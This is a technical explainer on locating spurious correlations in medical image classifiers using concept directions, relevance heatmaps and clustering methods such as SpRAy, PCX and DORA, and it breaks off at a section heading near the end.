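# Locating spurious correlations in image models with concept directions and relevance heatmaps

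## Spurious features in image classifiers and the steps for locating them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "melanoma" or "benign", to an image. Developers train it by running thousands of labelled images through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has no basis in the task. A classifier can come to depend on such a link without its developers noticing. Several research groups have developed methods for finding the feature, marking where it lies in the image, and checking whether it causes the classifier's mistakes.

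Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, deliberately created a spurious correlation in HyperKvasir, a public collection of endoscopy images from the digestive tract. They sorted the images into "disease" and "no disease", then inserted a timestamp, like those that scanning devices add, into 10% of the "disease" training images and none of the "no disease" images. The classifier they trained learned to recognize disease from the endoscopy images themselves, and also to treat a timestamp as a sign of disease. Its accuracy was 97% on test images without timestamps, but only 60% when every test image had one.

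The timestamp here is an artifact, meaning the image feature that carries a spurious correlation. An artifact can be medically meaningful. For example, a dermatologist has reasons for drawing on the skin beside a lesion, but the ink does not make the lesion malignant. An artifact can also be a property of the whole image, such as brightness, which can differ between scanners. Terminology varies in this field, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as other names for the same phenomenon.

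### Why ordinary testing misses the fault

Classifiers are usually tested by measuring their accuracy on images held back from training. These images come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the same correlation. Suppose the timestamps had come from a real device that one hospital used only on sick patients. Every timestamped test image would then show disease, so a classifier that predicted disease whenever it detected the digits would be right on all of those images, and relying on the timestamp would raise its test accuracy.

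A timestamp on a healthy patient's image exposes the faulty rule, because this is the one combination missing from the data. Researchers therefore make a biased test set by inserting the artifact into test images of all classes, and compare the network's results on it with those on the clean test set. The clean set alone does not reveal the fault, because without timestamps the rule has nothing to act on. Pahde and colleagues trained the same network (ResNet50, a standard design) with and without the inserted timestamps, and both versions scored 0.97 on clean images.

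Before the timestamp experiment, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for everyday photographs that was very good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had a source tag in the lower left corner, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

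In medical imaging, mistakes matter more and artifacts are harder to spot. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Their network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped to identify the hospital, but other clues were spread across the image, so no single region could be marked as the artifact. When the group divided the images into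 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify a National Institutes of Health radiograph with at least 95% certainty.

Testing at a new hospital is a better check than testing at the old one, but it can still miss spurious features. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a COVID-19 detector as several groups had, with positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another. Their network lost half its predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Some misleading differences between positive and negative images, such as how patients were positioned, were also present at the new hospitals, so part of the remaining performance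 was probably spurious too. Zech and colleagues raise a similar concern about pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### Layers, activations and heatmaps

These studies show that classifiers rely on artifacts. Locating that reliance requires examining the network's internals. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that the medical field has established that the reliance exists but not the mechanism behind it.

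A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of many units. A unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. The result is the unit's activation for that image. Units near the input tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns. The last layer produces one number per class, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the labelled images. If digits appear only in images of diseased patients, weights that detect digits reduce those errors as well as weights that detect an ulcer.

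In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer's activations form a stack of *m* maps, each showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Researchers often keep only the highest value from each map, which turns an image into a list of *m* numbers, or a point in *m*-dimensional space. If the timestamped images lie to one side of that space, the direction from the ordinary images towards them is a concept direction, also called a concept activation vector (CAV).

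Attribution runs the other way, from output to input. An attribution method takes one number that the network has produced and divides it among the units or pixels that led to it. Each share is that pixel's relevance. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the number back through the layers by fixed sharing rules, the shares are meant to add up to the original number:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

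where *f(x)* is the output for image *x* and *R_p* the relevance of pixel *p*. Colouring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap. It matters a great deal which number went in. A class heatmap divides up the score for a class such as "disease". A concept heatmap divides up the image's bias score, which is the projection of its activations onto the artifact's concept direction, and so shows where in the image that direction responds.

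### The test bed

Much of the quantitative evidence on locating artifacts this way comes from three medical image datasets that Pahde and colleagues prepared. Each dataset contains its original artifacts and one controlled artifact, which they inserted into a known share of the images in one class.

| Dataset and task | Real artifacts, with the label they tend to go with | Controlled artifact |
|---|---|---|
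| ISIC2019: 25,331 images of skin lesions, eight lesion types | Ruler and skin marker (malignant), band-aid (benign moles) | Microscope-like black circle in 20% of melanoma images |
| HyperKvasir: 10,662 endoscopy images, "disease" or "no disease" | Insertion tube ("no disease") | Timestamp in 10% of "disease" training images |
| CheXpert: 28,878 chest radiographs out of 224,316, enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or not | Pacemaker (cardiomegaly) | Raised brightness in 10% of cardiomegaly images |

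Borgli, Thambawita and colleagues (2020) describe the endoscopy images in *HyperKvasir, a comprehensive multi-class image and video dataset for gastrointestinal endoscopy*. The images come from routine examinations at Bærum Hospital in Norway between 2008 and 2016. Their description also suggests why the insertion tube is associated with "no disease". Two of the original 23 classes show views in which the endoscope bends back on itself, which tends to bring its tube into the picture, and Pahde and colleagues counted both classes as healthy. A printed overlay is also plausible in this setting, since some of the images already have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner showing the endoscope's position.

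Real artifacts are what anyone ultimately wants to find, but they make poor yardsticks. Somebody has to decide which images contain a band-aid and draw its outline, and there is no copy of the same lesion without the band-aid. With the timestamp, the experimenters know which images contain it and which pixels it covers, and they can produce any image twice, once with it and once without. Any difference in the network's response to the two versions is then due to the timestamp. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, the source of the timestamp design, used such pairs to measure the true change in activations,

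$$\Delta a(x) = a(\tilde{x}) - a(x)$$

where *x̃* is image *x* with the artifact added. That gives a direction against which to check the one learned from labels.

Tests with inserted artifacts have limits, even though the correct answer is known. Raised brightness affects the whole image, so there is no true region for a mask to match. Dreyer and colleagues also found that a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changes some images. An inserted timestamp is also far more uniform than band-aids, which vary in colour and shape, so a method that finds the timestamp may still do worse on artifacts already in the data.

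### The steps in order

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, set out a cycle of four phases: reveal the fault, label and localise the artifact, correct the model, evaluate it again. The 2025 work on medical images broke the labelling and localising into smaller steps. With testing the cause as a step of its own, the timestamp case runs like this:

1. Find suspect images. This takes the trained network, the images and their labels. Software groups images by the pattern of relevance behind each decision, and a person inspects the groups that look odd. The result is a small set of images that share the timestamp, and with it a first yes-or-no artifact label for every image.
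2. Learn a direction. The activations of one chosen layer go in, for images with and without the timestamp. A concept direction comes out.
3. Score the remaining images. The concept direction and the images so far labelled free of the timestamp go in, and a ranking by bias score comes out. A person checks the top of the list and corrects the labels. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat until the labels stop changing.
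4. Compute a concept heatmap. This takes a timestamped image and the direction, and returns a relevance value for each pixel.
5. Make a mask. Rescaling the heatmap to weights between 0 and 1 gives a soft mask. Cutting the soft mask at a threshold gives a binary mask, in which each pixel is either in or out.
6. Test the cause. The network and altered images go in, with the timestamp added, removed or changed. What comes out is the change in the class output.
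7. Correct the network and test it again. This takes the network together with the masks or the direction, and returns a revised network with its scores on the clean and biased test sets. If another artifact turns up, the cycle starts over.

People are involved in steps 1 and 3 because an odd group of images may reflect a rare but valid medical sign, and telling that apart from an artifact usually takes someone who knows the field.

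### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Step 5 can yield a mask that sits neatly over the timestamp in an image the network got wrong. It is tempting to conclude that the timestamp caused the mistake. But that conclusion rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Presence*: the artifact is in the image.
- *Encoding*: the network's activations carry information about the artifact, and that information comes from this place in the image.
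- *Dependence*: the class output changes when the artifact changes and everything else stays the same.
- *Cause of this error*: the network would have got this particular image right without the artifact.

A classifier may not depend on a spurious feature even when the feature is present in the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a second classifier, a deep neural network, on the horse photographs. Although the source tag correlated with the label, removing it left the network's decision virtually unchanged.

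The gap between encoding and dependence is harder to see, and it matters most for heatmaps. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove that it exists with a very small construction, which they apply to drone video but which carries over directly. Imagine a layer with just two activations, *M* for the timestamp and *Z* for the state of the tissue, where the two vary independently. The classifier answers "disease" whenever *Z* is positive. A concept direction along *M* detects the timestamp perfectly, and a heatmap for that direction would light up the digits. The output never depends on them. Su and Zhang define use by intervention instead: a classifier *f* uses *M* if

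$$P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2))$$

for some pair of values, where *O* is the input and *do* means setting *M* by hand, as opposed to picking out images in which it happens to have that value. They also separate information that is present in the activations from information that a given kind of readout can recover. A concept direction is a linear readout, so failing to find one does not prove that the network ignores the timestamp.

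This happens in trained networks too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which clinical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. *DDxBasis* (2026) gives an example from chest radiographs. The classifier ranked patients slightly better when the film's rotation agreed with the usual pattern for the diagnosis than when it went against it, a gap of 0.046 in AUC. Rotated films have black corners, but these did not cause the gap. Filling them in cut the black area from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, and the gap remained, at 0.051.

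Showing that a network generally depends on a spurious feature does not establish what caused its error on a single image. The ResNet50 trained on timestamps labelled 2% of healthy test images "disease" without the timestamp, and 48% when all of them carried it. Of the 48 or so errors in every 100 healthy images with a timestamp, about two would probably have occurred anyway, and a concept heatmap may mark the digits just as clearly in those two as in the other 46. Running each image again without the timestamp distinguishes the two groups.

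## Finding suspect images and features when the artifact is unknown

Someone who already suspects timestamps can search the images for them. Finding an artifact is harder when the only clue is that some unknown feature in a large set of skin images might be spuriously correlated with a label. Reading class heatmaps one at a time is slow, and Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) point out in *DORA* that explanations of single predictions are poor at revealing unexpected artifacts. Researchers have therefore built methods that compare hundreds or thousands of explanations at once, so a person can examine just the few groups that stand out.

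Most of these methods can start from the same table, which has a row for each of *n* images of one class and a column for each of the *m* units in a chosen layer. To fill it in, the analyst uses LRP to pass each image's class score back to that layer and records how much relevance each unit receives. In a convolutional layer, a unit here means one whole map, usually reduced to its highest value. Similar rows represent images that the network classified in much the same way, so the analyst can compare rows to find suspect images. Comparing columns helps find suspect units, because units with similar columns contribute to the same predictions.

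### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in the study that exposed the horse tag. The original version compares pixels, not units:

1. Compute a class heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps.
3. Group the heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Draw the groups on a two-dimensional map, using a program such as t-SNE or UMAP that places similar items close together, and look at the images in each group.

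For step 2, Pahde and colleagues use the cosine distance,

$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{R(x)\cdot R(x')}{\|R(x)\|\,\|R(x')\|}$$

where *R(x)* is the heatmap of image *x* written out as a list of pixel values. The distance is 0 when two heatmaps have the same pattern, however strong or faint, and 1 when their relevant pixels do not overlap at all.

Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as points in a graph and gives more similar heatmaps heavier links. It computes the eigenvalues of the matrix *L = D − W*, where *W* holds the link weights and the diagonal matrix *D* holds each point's total weight. If the heatmaps fell into *k* groups with no links between them, exactly *k* eigenvalues would be zero. In real data the groups are weakly linked, so *k* eigenvalues are close to zero, and a jump in size after the *k*-th smallest (an eigengap) suggests *k* groups. The choice of this particular algorithm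 does not seem to matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for preferring it to other clustering techniques.

The same study gives a small example of a good result. In a set of handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all the other images were white. SpRAy separated the images of class "0" into two distinct clusters, those the network classified by colour and those it classified by shape.

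SpRAy found four groups in the horse photographs. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it lay on the source tag, with one group for portrait pictures and one for landscape pictures. SpRAy also revealed a problem that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Large eigengaps for "aeroplane" led them to examine the deep network, which had ignored the horse tag. Because that network accepts only square pictures, they had padded the edges, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and padding the pictures differently strongly affected its output.

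### From pixels to a middle layer

The source tag produced two groups, which hints at a weakness. SpRAy on pixels compares positions, so it works best for an artifact that stays in one place. Pahde and colleagues ran it on melanoma images, using a ResNet50 trained on skin lesions. The images with a black microscope circle formed a cluster, because the circle always surrounds the lesion, but those with rulers were spread across the whole map. A ruler along the top edge and a ruler down the left side share almost no pixels, so their heatmaps are about as far apart as those of two unrelated images.

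They then repeated the analysis on relevance from a middle layer, after the third of the network's four main blocks. They kept only the highest relevance from each map, which discards its position, so a unit that responds to evenly spaced ticks receives relevance wherever the ruler lies. This time the ruler images grouped together. The microscope cluster also became more varied than in pixel space. With the controlled microscope circle in the training data, the method found a second cluster of images with a different kind of black circle.

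Middle-layer SpRAy has the best record on real medical artifacts. In the skin images, it isolated band-aids among benign moles, and skin markers and light reflections among benign keratoses. In chest radiographs, it isolated pacemakers and, in a separate test, images with raised brightness, an artifact that has no specific location in the image.

SpRAy is also harder to use on large datasets. Early uses covered a few hundred images each, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended it to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Inspecting 1,000 cluster maps would be tedious. According to Pahde and colleagues, the extended method ranks the classes by Fisher discriminant analysis, which gives a high score to classes whose clusters lie far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster, and a person starts with the highest-scoring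 classes.

### When the artifact is the normal case

SpRAy users usually look for outliers, which assumes that the artifact is rare. Pahde and colleagues tested this assumption on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, by inserting static noise into half of the recordings labelled with a thickened heart muscle. The affected recordings formed a coherent cluster, but it did not stand apart from the rest because the model relied on the noise for half of the class. Endoscopy images with an insertion tube also formed a coherent cluster that did not stand out.

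Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method from Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, examine the ordinary cases as well. PCX takes the rows of the relevance table for one class and fits a Gaussian mixture to them:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here *ν* is one image's row of unit relevances. Each Gaussian describes a cluster of images with centre *μ_i*, shape *Σ_i* and share *λ_i* of the class. The centre is a prototype, a typical way the model arrives at this label, and the nearest training image illustrates it. An image with a low log *p(ν)* is an outlier. For any image, the difference *ν − μ_i* shows which units contributed more or less than usual for that prototype.

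The ImageNet class "carton" shows why both prototypes and outliers need checking. The most relevant feature in its main prototype was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image, which a search for outliers would have missed. A different fault appeared among the outliers, where a cluster of images showed cats sitting in cartons and the cat features raised the network's confidence in "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes, the cat images formed a separate one.

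In the electrocardiogram test, one prototype was based on the static noise and covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share that contained noise. PCX also produced a separate prototype for the timestamp and, in the "no disease" class, one whose typical images all contained the insertion tube. It was less helpful with pacemakers because no single prototype represented them, although one unit that seemed to respond to such objects had high relevance in every prototype. On a vision transformer, PCX separated the endoscopy images by clinically valid features and produced no prototype centred on the artifact.

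Relevance seems to be the right quantity to cluster. Dreyer and colleagues tested how well fitted mixtures could pick out images from other, closely related animal classes. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.83 with LRP relevances, depending on the network, but only between 0.54 and 0.58 with the units' highest activations, which is not far above guessing. Activations record everything a layer detects, including much that has no bearing on the class.

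PCX requires the analyst to choose the number of prototypes. Using more prototypes improves the fit, but the prototypes then change more from one subset of the data to another. Estimates of the shapes *Σ_i* also become unstable when there are few images. For a layer with 512 units, one full *Σ_i* requires estimating 131,328 separate numbers, and many medical classes have only a few hundred images. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends PCX beyond classifiers to networks that outline or box objects, with one row of relevances per predicted outline or box.

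### Starting from the units

The other approach is to compare columns. Pahde and colleagues compute the cosine distance between every pair of units and plot the units on a map. This relies on large networks having many near-duplicate units, so that units for common lesion patterns have many neighbours and units for something unrelated to the task lie far from the others.

A dot on such a map means nothing until someone knows what the unit responds to. The traditional answer is to show the images that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, proposed relevance maximisation instead, which ranks the images by

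$$T(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid y)$$

where *i* runs over the positions in the unit's map and *R_i(x | y)* is the relevance at that position for class *y*. The top handful of images stand for the unit. Each comes with a class heatmap restricted to the relevance that passed through this unit, so that everything else in the picture can be greyed out.

The two rankings can give different impressions of the same unit. For an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, Achtibat and colleagues found the units most relevant in the watermarked region. Judged by the images that activated them most, these units seemed to respond to white strokes, but the images in which they were most relevant showed written characters. The group then listed the classes for which one of these units mattered, and found similar watermarks, often too faint to notice, in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net"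 and "can opener". The unit was not simply a watermark detector, since it also helped the network to recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads.

Inspecting units has caught an artifact that SpRAy missed. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside a hand to mark which side of the body it belongs to. A public set of children's hand radiographs shows all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and a network can estimate bone age from the letter's size. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues found this artifact with relevance maximisation but saw no corresponding SpRAy cluster. They do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that the letter's size varies continuously, so the images don't form separate groups. Both methods found band-aids, which are either present or absent.

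On the skin images, unit clustering isolated rulers, band-aids, reflections, white hairs and a bluish tint. The melanoma and benign keratosis classes used exactly the same ruler units. The timestamp units formed a coherent set but did not stand apart from the other units, even though the timestamped images were clear outliers under SpRAy. With the electrocardiogram noise, the units were outliers but the recordings looked ordinary. An analyst who looked for outliers only among the samples or only among the units would therefore have missed one of these two artifacts.

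This approach fails most clearly on raised brightness. No unit stood out, and when Pahde and colleagues looked up the units that PCX had linked to the bright images, the pictures for those units were chest radiographs that showed no sign that exposure was the common factor. The brightness is easier to see when a whole cluster of bright images is set beside a cluster of normal ones.

### Finding odd units without the training data

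All of this requires images that contain the artifact. DORA (short for data-agnostic representation analysis), the method of Bykov and colleagues, does without images altogether. For each unit, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it until the unit's activation is as high as it can get. It then feeds the resulting synthetic pictures to the network and records how strongly every unit in the layer responds on average. This gives each unit *i* a list of responses *r_i*, and the distance between two units is

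$$d(i, j) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)\right)}$$

An outlier detector then flags units far from the rest. In a controlled test, the group trained one network on 200 classes of photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether the ten digit outputs were flagged. The AUC averaged 0.76 across five outlier detectors, ranging from 0.61 to 0.87. A variant that compares only how two units respond to each other's pictures averaged 0.89. Correlating the units' activations on real images, a much simpler measure, gave 0.80, so DORA's main advantage is that it needs no data.

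In three widely used ImageNet networks, some of the outlying units appeared to detect Chinese and Latin lettering. Pahde and colleagues used DORA on the melanoma network and found units that respond to rulers and white hair. However, synthetic pictures are harder to interpret than photographs, and some of the outliers that Bykov and colleagues found were useful features that were merely unlike the others.

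### One class at a time, and a person at the end

Pahde and colleagues run these analyses on one class at a time. When the images include both melanomas and moles, the largest differences between explanations are those between the two classes, and the clusters may simply reproduce the labels. Within melanoma, the remaining differences are in how the network arrives at "melanoma". The analysis has to be repeated for each class, because an artifact may show up clearly in one class and hardly at all in another.

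Clustering methods cannot determine whether an unusual group is a fault, because rulers and a rare but correctly recognised form of melanoma can both produce an outlying cluster. In the horse photographs, whether a classifier should use hurdles depends on its purpose, since hurdles do appear with horses outside the dataset. Anders and colleagues likewise argue that whether a feature counts as an artifact often depends on what people expect of the model.

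How well people can tell whether a model relies on an artifact depends on the type of explanation they see. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another not to, then asked volunteers which was which, 25 for each type of explanation. Those who saw unit heatmaps with example images recognised reliance on the border 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. With integrated gradients, a common kind of class heatmap, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, no better than guessing, yet that group reported the highest confidence. The volunteers knew to look for the border, so people searching for an unknown artifact would probably do worse.

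### Cleaner features and automatic labels

Units like the one for lettering and whiskers are hard to judge because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with each feature standing for one thing. Pahde and colleagues suggest looking for artifacts among these features. They also mention tools that use large pretrained models to describe each unit in words. A developer could then search the descriptions for "ruler", or list what belongs in a skin image and inspect the units whose descriptions don't match the list. The paper's experiments use neither approach, so the successes and failures above don't show how well either would work. Word descriptions should work better for rulers and band-aids than for a slight shift in brightness, which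 a description of the picture's contents could easily leave out.

### Choosing a method

Middle-layer SpRAy and PCX use the same table of relevances, so running both costs little more than running one. They are a sensible start when nothing is known about the artifact. Any hint about its nature helps to narrow the choice:

| Kind of artifact | Method to try first | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
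| Fixed place in the picture: source tag, padding, microscope circle | SpRAy on class heatmaps | One artifact may split into several clusters if its place varies |
| Movable object: ruler, band-aid, pacemaker | SpRAy on middle-layer relevance, then unit clustering | The result depends on the layer |
| Common within its class: insertion tube, watermark | PCX | Needs enough images and a good choice of the number of prototypes |
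| Property of the whole image: brightness | SpRAy on middle-layer relevance, or PCX | Pictures of single units do not reveal it |
| Cue that varies by degree: size of the "L" marker | Relevance maximisation, unit by unit | Slow, and there may be no cluster to point the way |
| Any, when the training images are unavailable | DORA | Synthetic pictures are hard to interpret |

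## Learning a direction that stands for the artifact

Clustering typically gives an analyst a small set of images, out of many thousands, that share an artifact such as a band-aid or a timestamp. To find the other images with the artifact, and later to mark it in each one, the analyst needs a numerical description of what the images have in common inside the network. A single unit can sometimes provide this, but many units respond to several things at once, like the one that responds to both lettering and whiskers. A direction in a layer's activation space is more flexible because it can combine any number of units in any proportion.

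### Two ways to compute the direction

Both methods start from the activations *a_i* of *n* images at one layer and a label *t_i* for each image, +1 if it contains the artifact and −1 if it does not. The older method trains a linear classifier on these activations. Such a classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The most common choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

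$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\right) + \lambda \|w\|$$

The first term penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weights small. The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, and analysts use it as the concept direction.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that separating the groups is the wrong goal, because the weights that do it best need not describe how the artifact changes the activations. Their alternative, the Pattern-CAV, turns the problem around and predicts each activation from the label. The solution is the covariance between activations and label, divided by the variance of the label:

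$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

With two possible labels this becomes very simple. Write the labels as 1 and 0, and let *p* be the share of images with the artifact. The covariance is then *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two group means, and the variance of the label is *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$h = \bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}$$

The direction is the average activation of the images with the artifact minus the average activation of the images without it. Computing it requires no tuning, whereas an SVM's direction depends on *λ*.

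### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

An example with two activations shows the difference. Suppose a timestamp raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Both activations also vary with the brightness of the tissue, a distractor unrelated to timestamps. Let brightness act along the direction (sin *τ*, cos *τ*) with variance 1, and let each activation have independent noise of variance *σ²*.

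The difference of means comes out as (1, 0), apart from sampling error, because brightness averages out to the same value in both groups. A classifier can do better at telling the groups apart. The second activation indicates how bright the tissue is, so subtracting some of it from the first removes part of the unwanted variation. The best weights are proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right)$$

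If brightness affects both activations equally (*τ* = 45°) and *σ²* is 0.1, the weights are (1, −0.83), which is 40° away from the true direction. These weights detect timestamps well, but as a description of timestamps they wrongly imply that a timestamp lowers the second activation.

Differences in scale cause a similar error. If one activation's values become a thousand times larger, its entry in the difference of means correctly grows a thousandfold, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression, another linear classifier, shrinks to a thousandth. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, although analysts often skip that step.

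To test whether this matters in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to skin images, brightened hand radiographs, and used computer-generated birds whose parts they could swap. They measured the cosine between each learned direction and the true change in activations, which they knew from pairs of images with and without the feature. In VGG16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of means was closer to the true change at every layer on all three datasets, although the SVM separated the images better. The units with the largest entries in the difference-of-means direction for timestamps responded to the timestamp, while those in the SVM direction included units that responded to other things.

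They conclude that an SVM suits detecting whether an image contains the artifact, while the difference of means is better for work that relies on the direction itself, such as correcting the model.

### Positions and signs

In a convolutional layer, an analyst can give each position in a feature map its own weight or first pool each map into a single number. Near the end of ResNet50, at the usual image size, the layers have 2,048 maps with 49 positions each, so weighting each position separately means fitting about 100,000 weights, often to 100 images or fewer. Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest value in each map, which leaves 2,048 weights to fit.

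Pooling by summing amounts to requiring one weight *α_c* per map *c*, whatever the position:

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{h,w} \alpha_c\, z_{c,h,w} = \sum_c \alpha_c\, s_c, \qquad s_c = \sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}$$

where *z* is the activation at row *h* and column *w*. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, derive this and point out that averaging gives the same direction as summing. They expect the maximum to reduce the influence of an object's size as well, but did not test it. They also found a typical fault of unpooled directions. Directions for "building" often relied on a feature in the upper corners of the photograph, probably as a sign of sky and therefore of an outdoor scene. Pooled directions did so much less.

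The sign of the direction is a convention that has changed between papers. In *Reveal to Revise*, the direction runs from images with the artifact to images without it. In the later work on medical images, it runs the other way, so a high score means the artifact is probably present. Mixing the two conventions reverses the ranking of images and swaps positive and negative relevance in the concept heatmap, so a mask built from the positive relevance would leave out the artifact. The mistake is easy to catch because images known to contain the artifact should have the higher average score. An AUC near 0 instead of near 1 also indicates the mistake.

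### Ranking images and correcting labels

The formula for an image's bias score is

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

that is, each activation multiplied by the matching entry of *h*, all added up. Pahde and colleagues use it in the loop of ranking images, correcting labels and refitting the direction, with a person inspecting a fixed number of images from the top of the list each time.

Some high-scoring images contained a ruler or pacemaker that had not been labeled. One image with a high score for skin marker had barely visible ink. For the controlled artifacts, high-scoring "clean" images contained natural artifacts that resembled the inserted timestamp or microscope circle.

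As described, the loop checks only images labelled as free of the artifact, so a picture wrongly labelled as containing a band-aid stays in the positive group and keeps distorting the direction. Inspecting the lowest-scoring images in that group would catch such cases. A narrow starting set is harder to fix, because if all the first examples are blue band-aids, beige ones may rank too low for anyone to see them.

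Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that uses relevances for one class instead of activations, both to learn the direction and to score images. This is useful when a feature is an artifact for one class but valid evidence for another, because activations don't depend on which class is being explained.

### Directions compared with single units

The better the ranking, the fewer images a person has to inspect. Pahde and colleagues measured ranking quality for SVM directions and for the best single unit in each layer, chosen on separate validation images. Their main measure is average precision, which is calculated by finding, at each image with the artifact, the share of images up to that point in the ranking that contain it, and then averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the artifact's share of all the images. The results for VGG16 are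 below, with the direction first and the best unit second.

| Artifact | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.99 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| Ruler | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.56 |
| Microscope circle | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.78 |
| Timestamp | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.83 |
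| Pacemaker | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.41 |
| Raised brightness | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.12 | 1.00 / 0.47 |

Directions usually detect an artifact better than single units do, often by a wide margin. The difference is clearest for brightness, which no single unit in the first three of these layers detects well, though a combination of units finds nearly every bright image. For pacemakers, the layer matters as much as the method, and the direction's average precision rises from 0.16 at the 4th layer to 0.87 at the 10th. The simple patterns that early layers detect are probably not enough to tell a pacemaker from other sharp-edged objects in a chest radiograph.

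The timestamp is an exception. At the last convolutional layer, a single unit scores 0.83 and the direction only 0.43. The best unit also beats the direction for pacemakers in the last block of ResNet50, by 0.95 to 0.77. A single unit is itself a direction, with 1 in one entry and 0 in all the others, so the SVM could have found it. But the SVM has many weights to fit and few examples of the artifact, so it probably gave weight to units that helped only on the training images. Checking the best single unit takes little extra work.

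The timestamp also shows why AUC alone can mislead. The direction with an average precision of 0.43 had an AUC of 0.98. When an artifact is rare and even a small share of the clean images score high, they can outnumber the images with the artifact at the top of the ranking. The best layer for ranking may also not be the best for localisation. Of these four layers, the 4th ranks timestamped images best but locates the timestamp worst.

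### When the direction learns the artifact's companions

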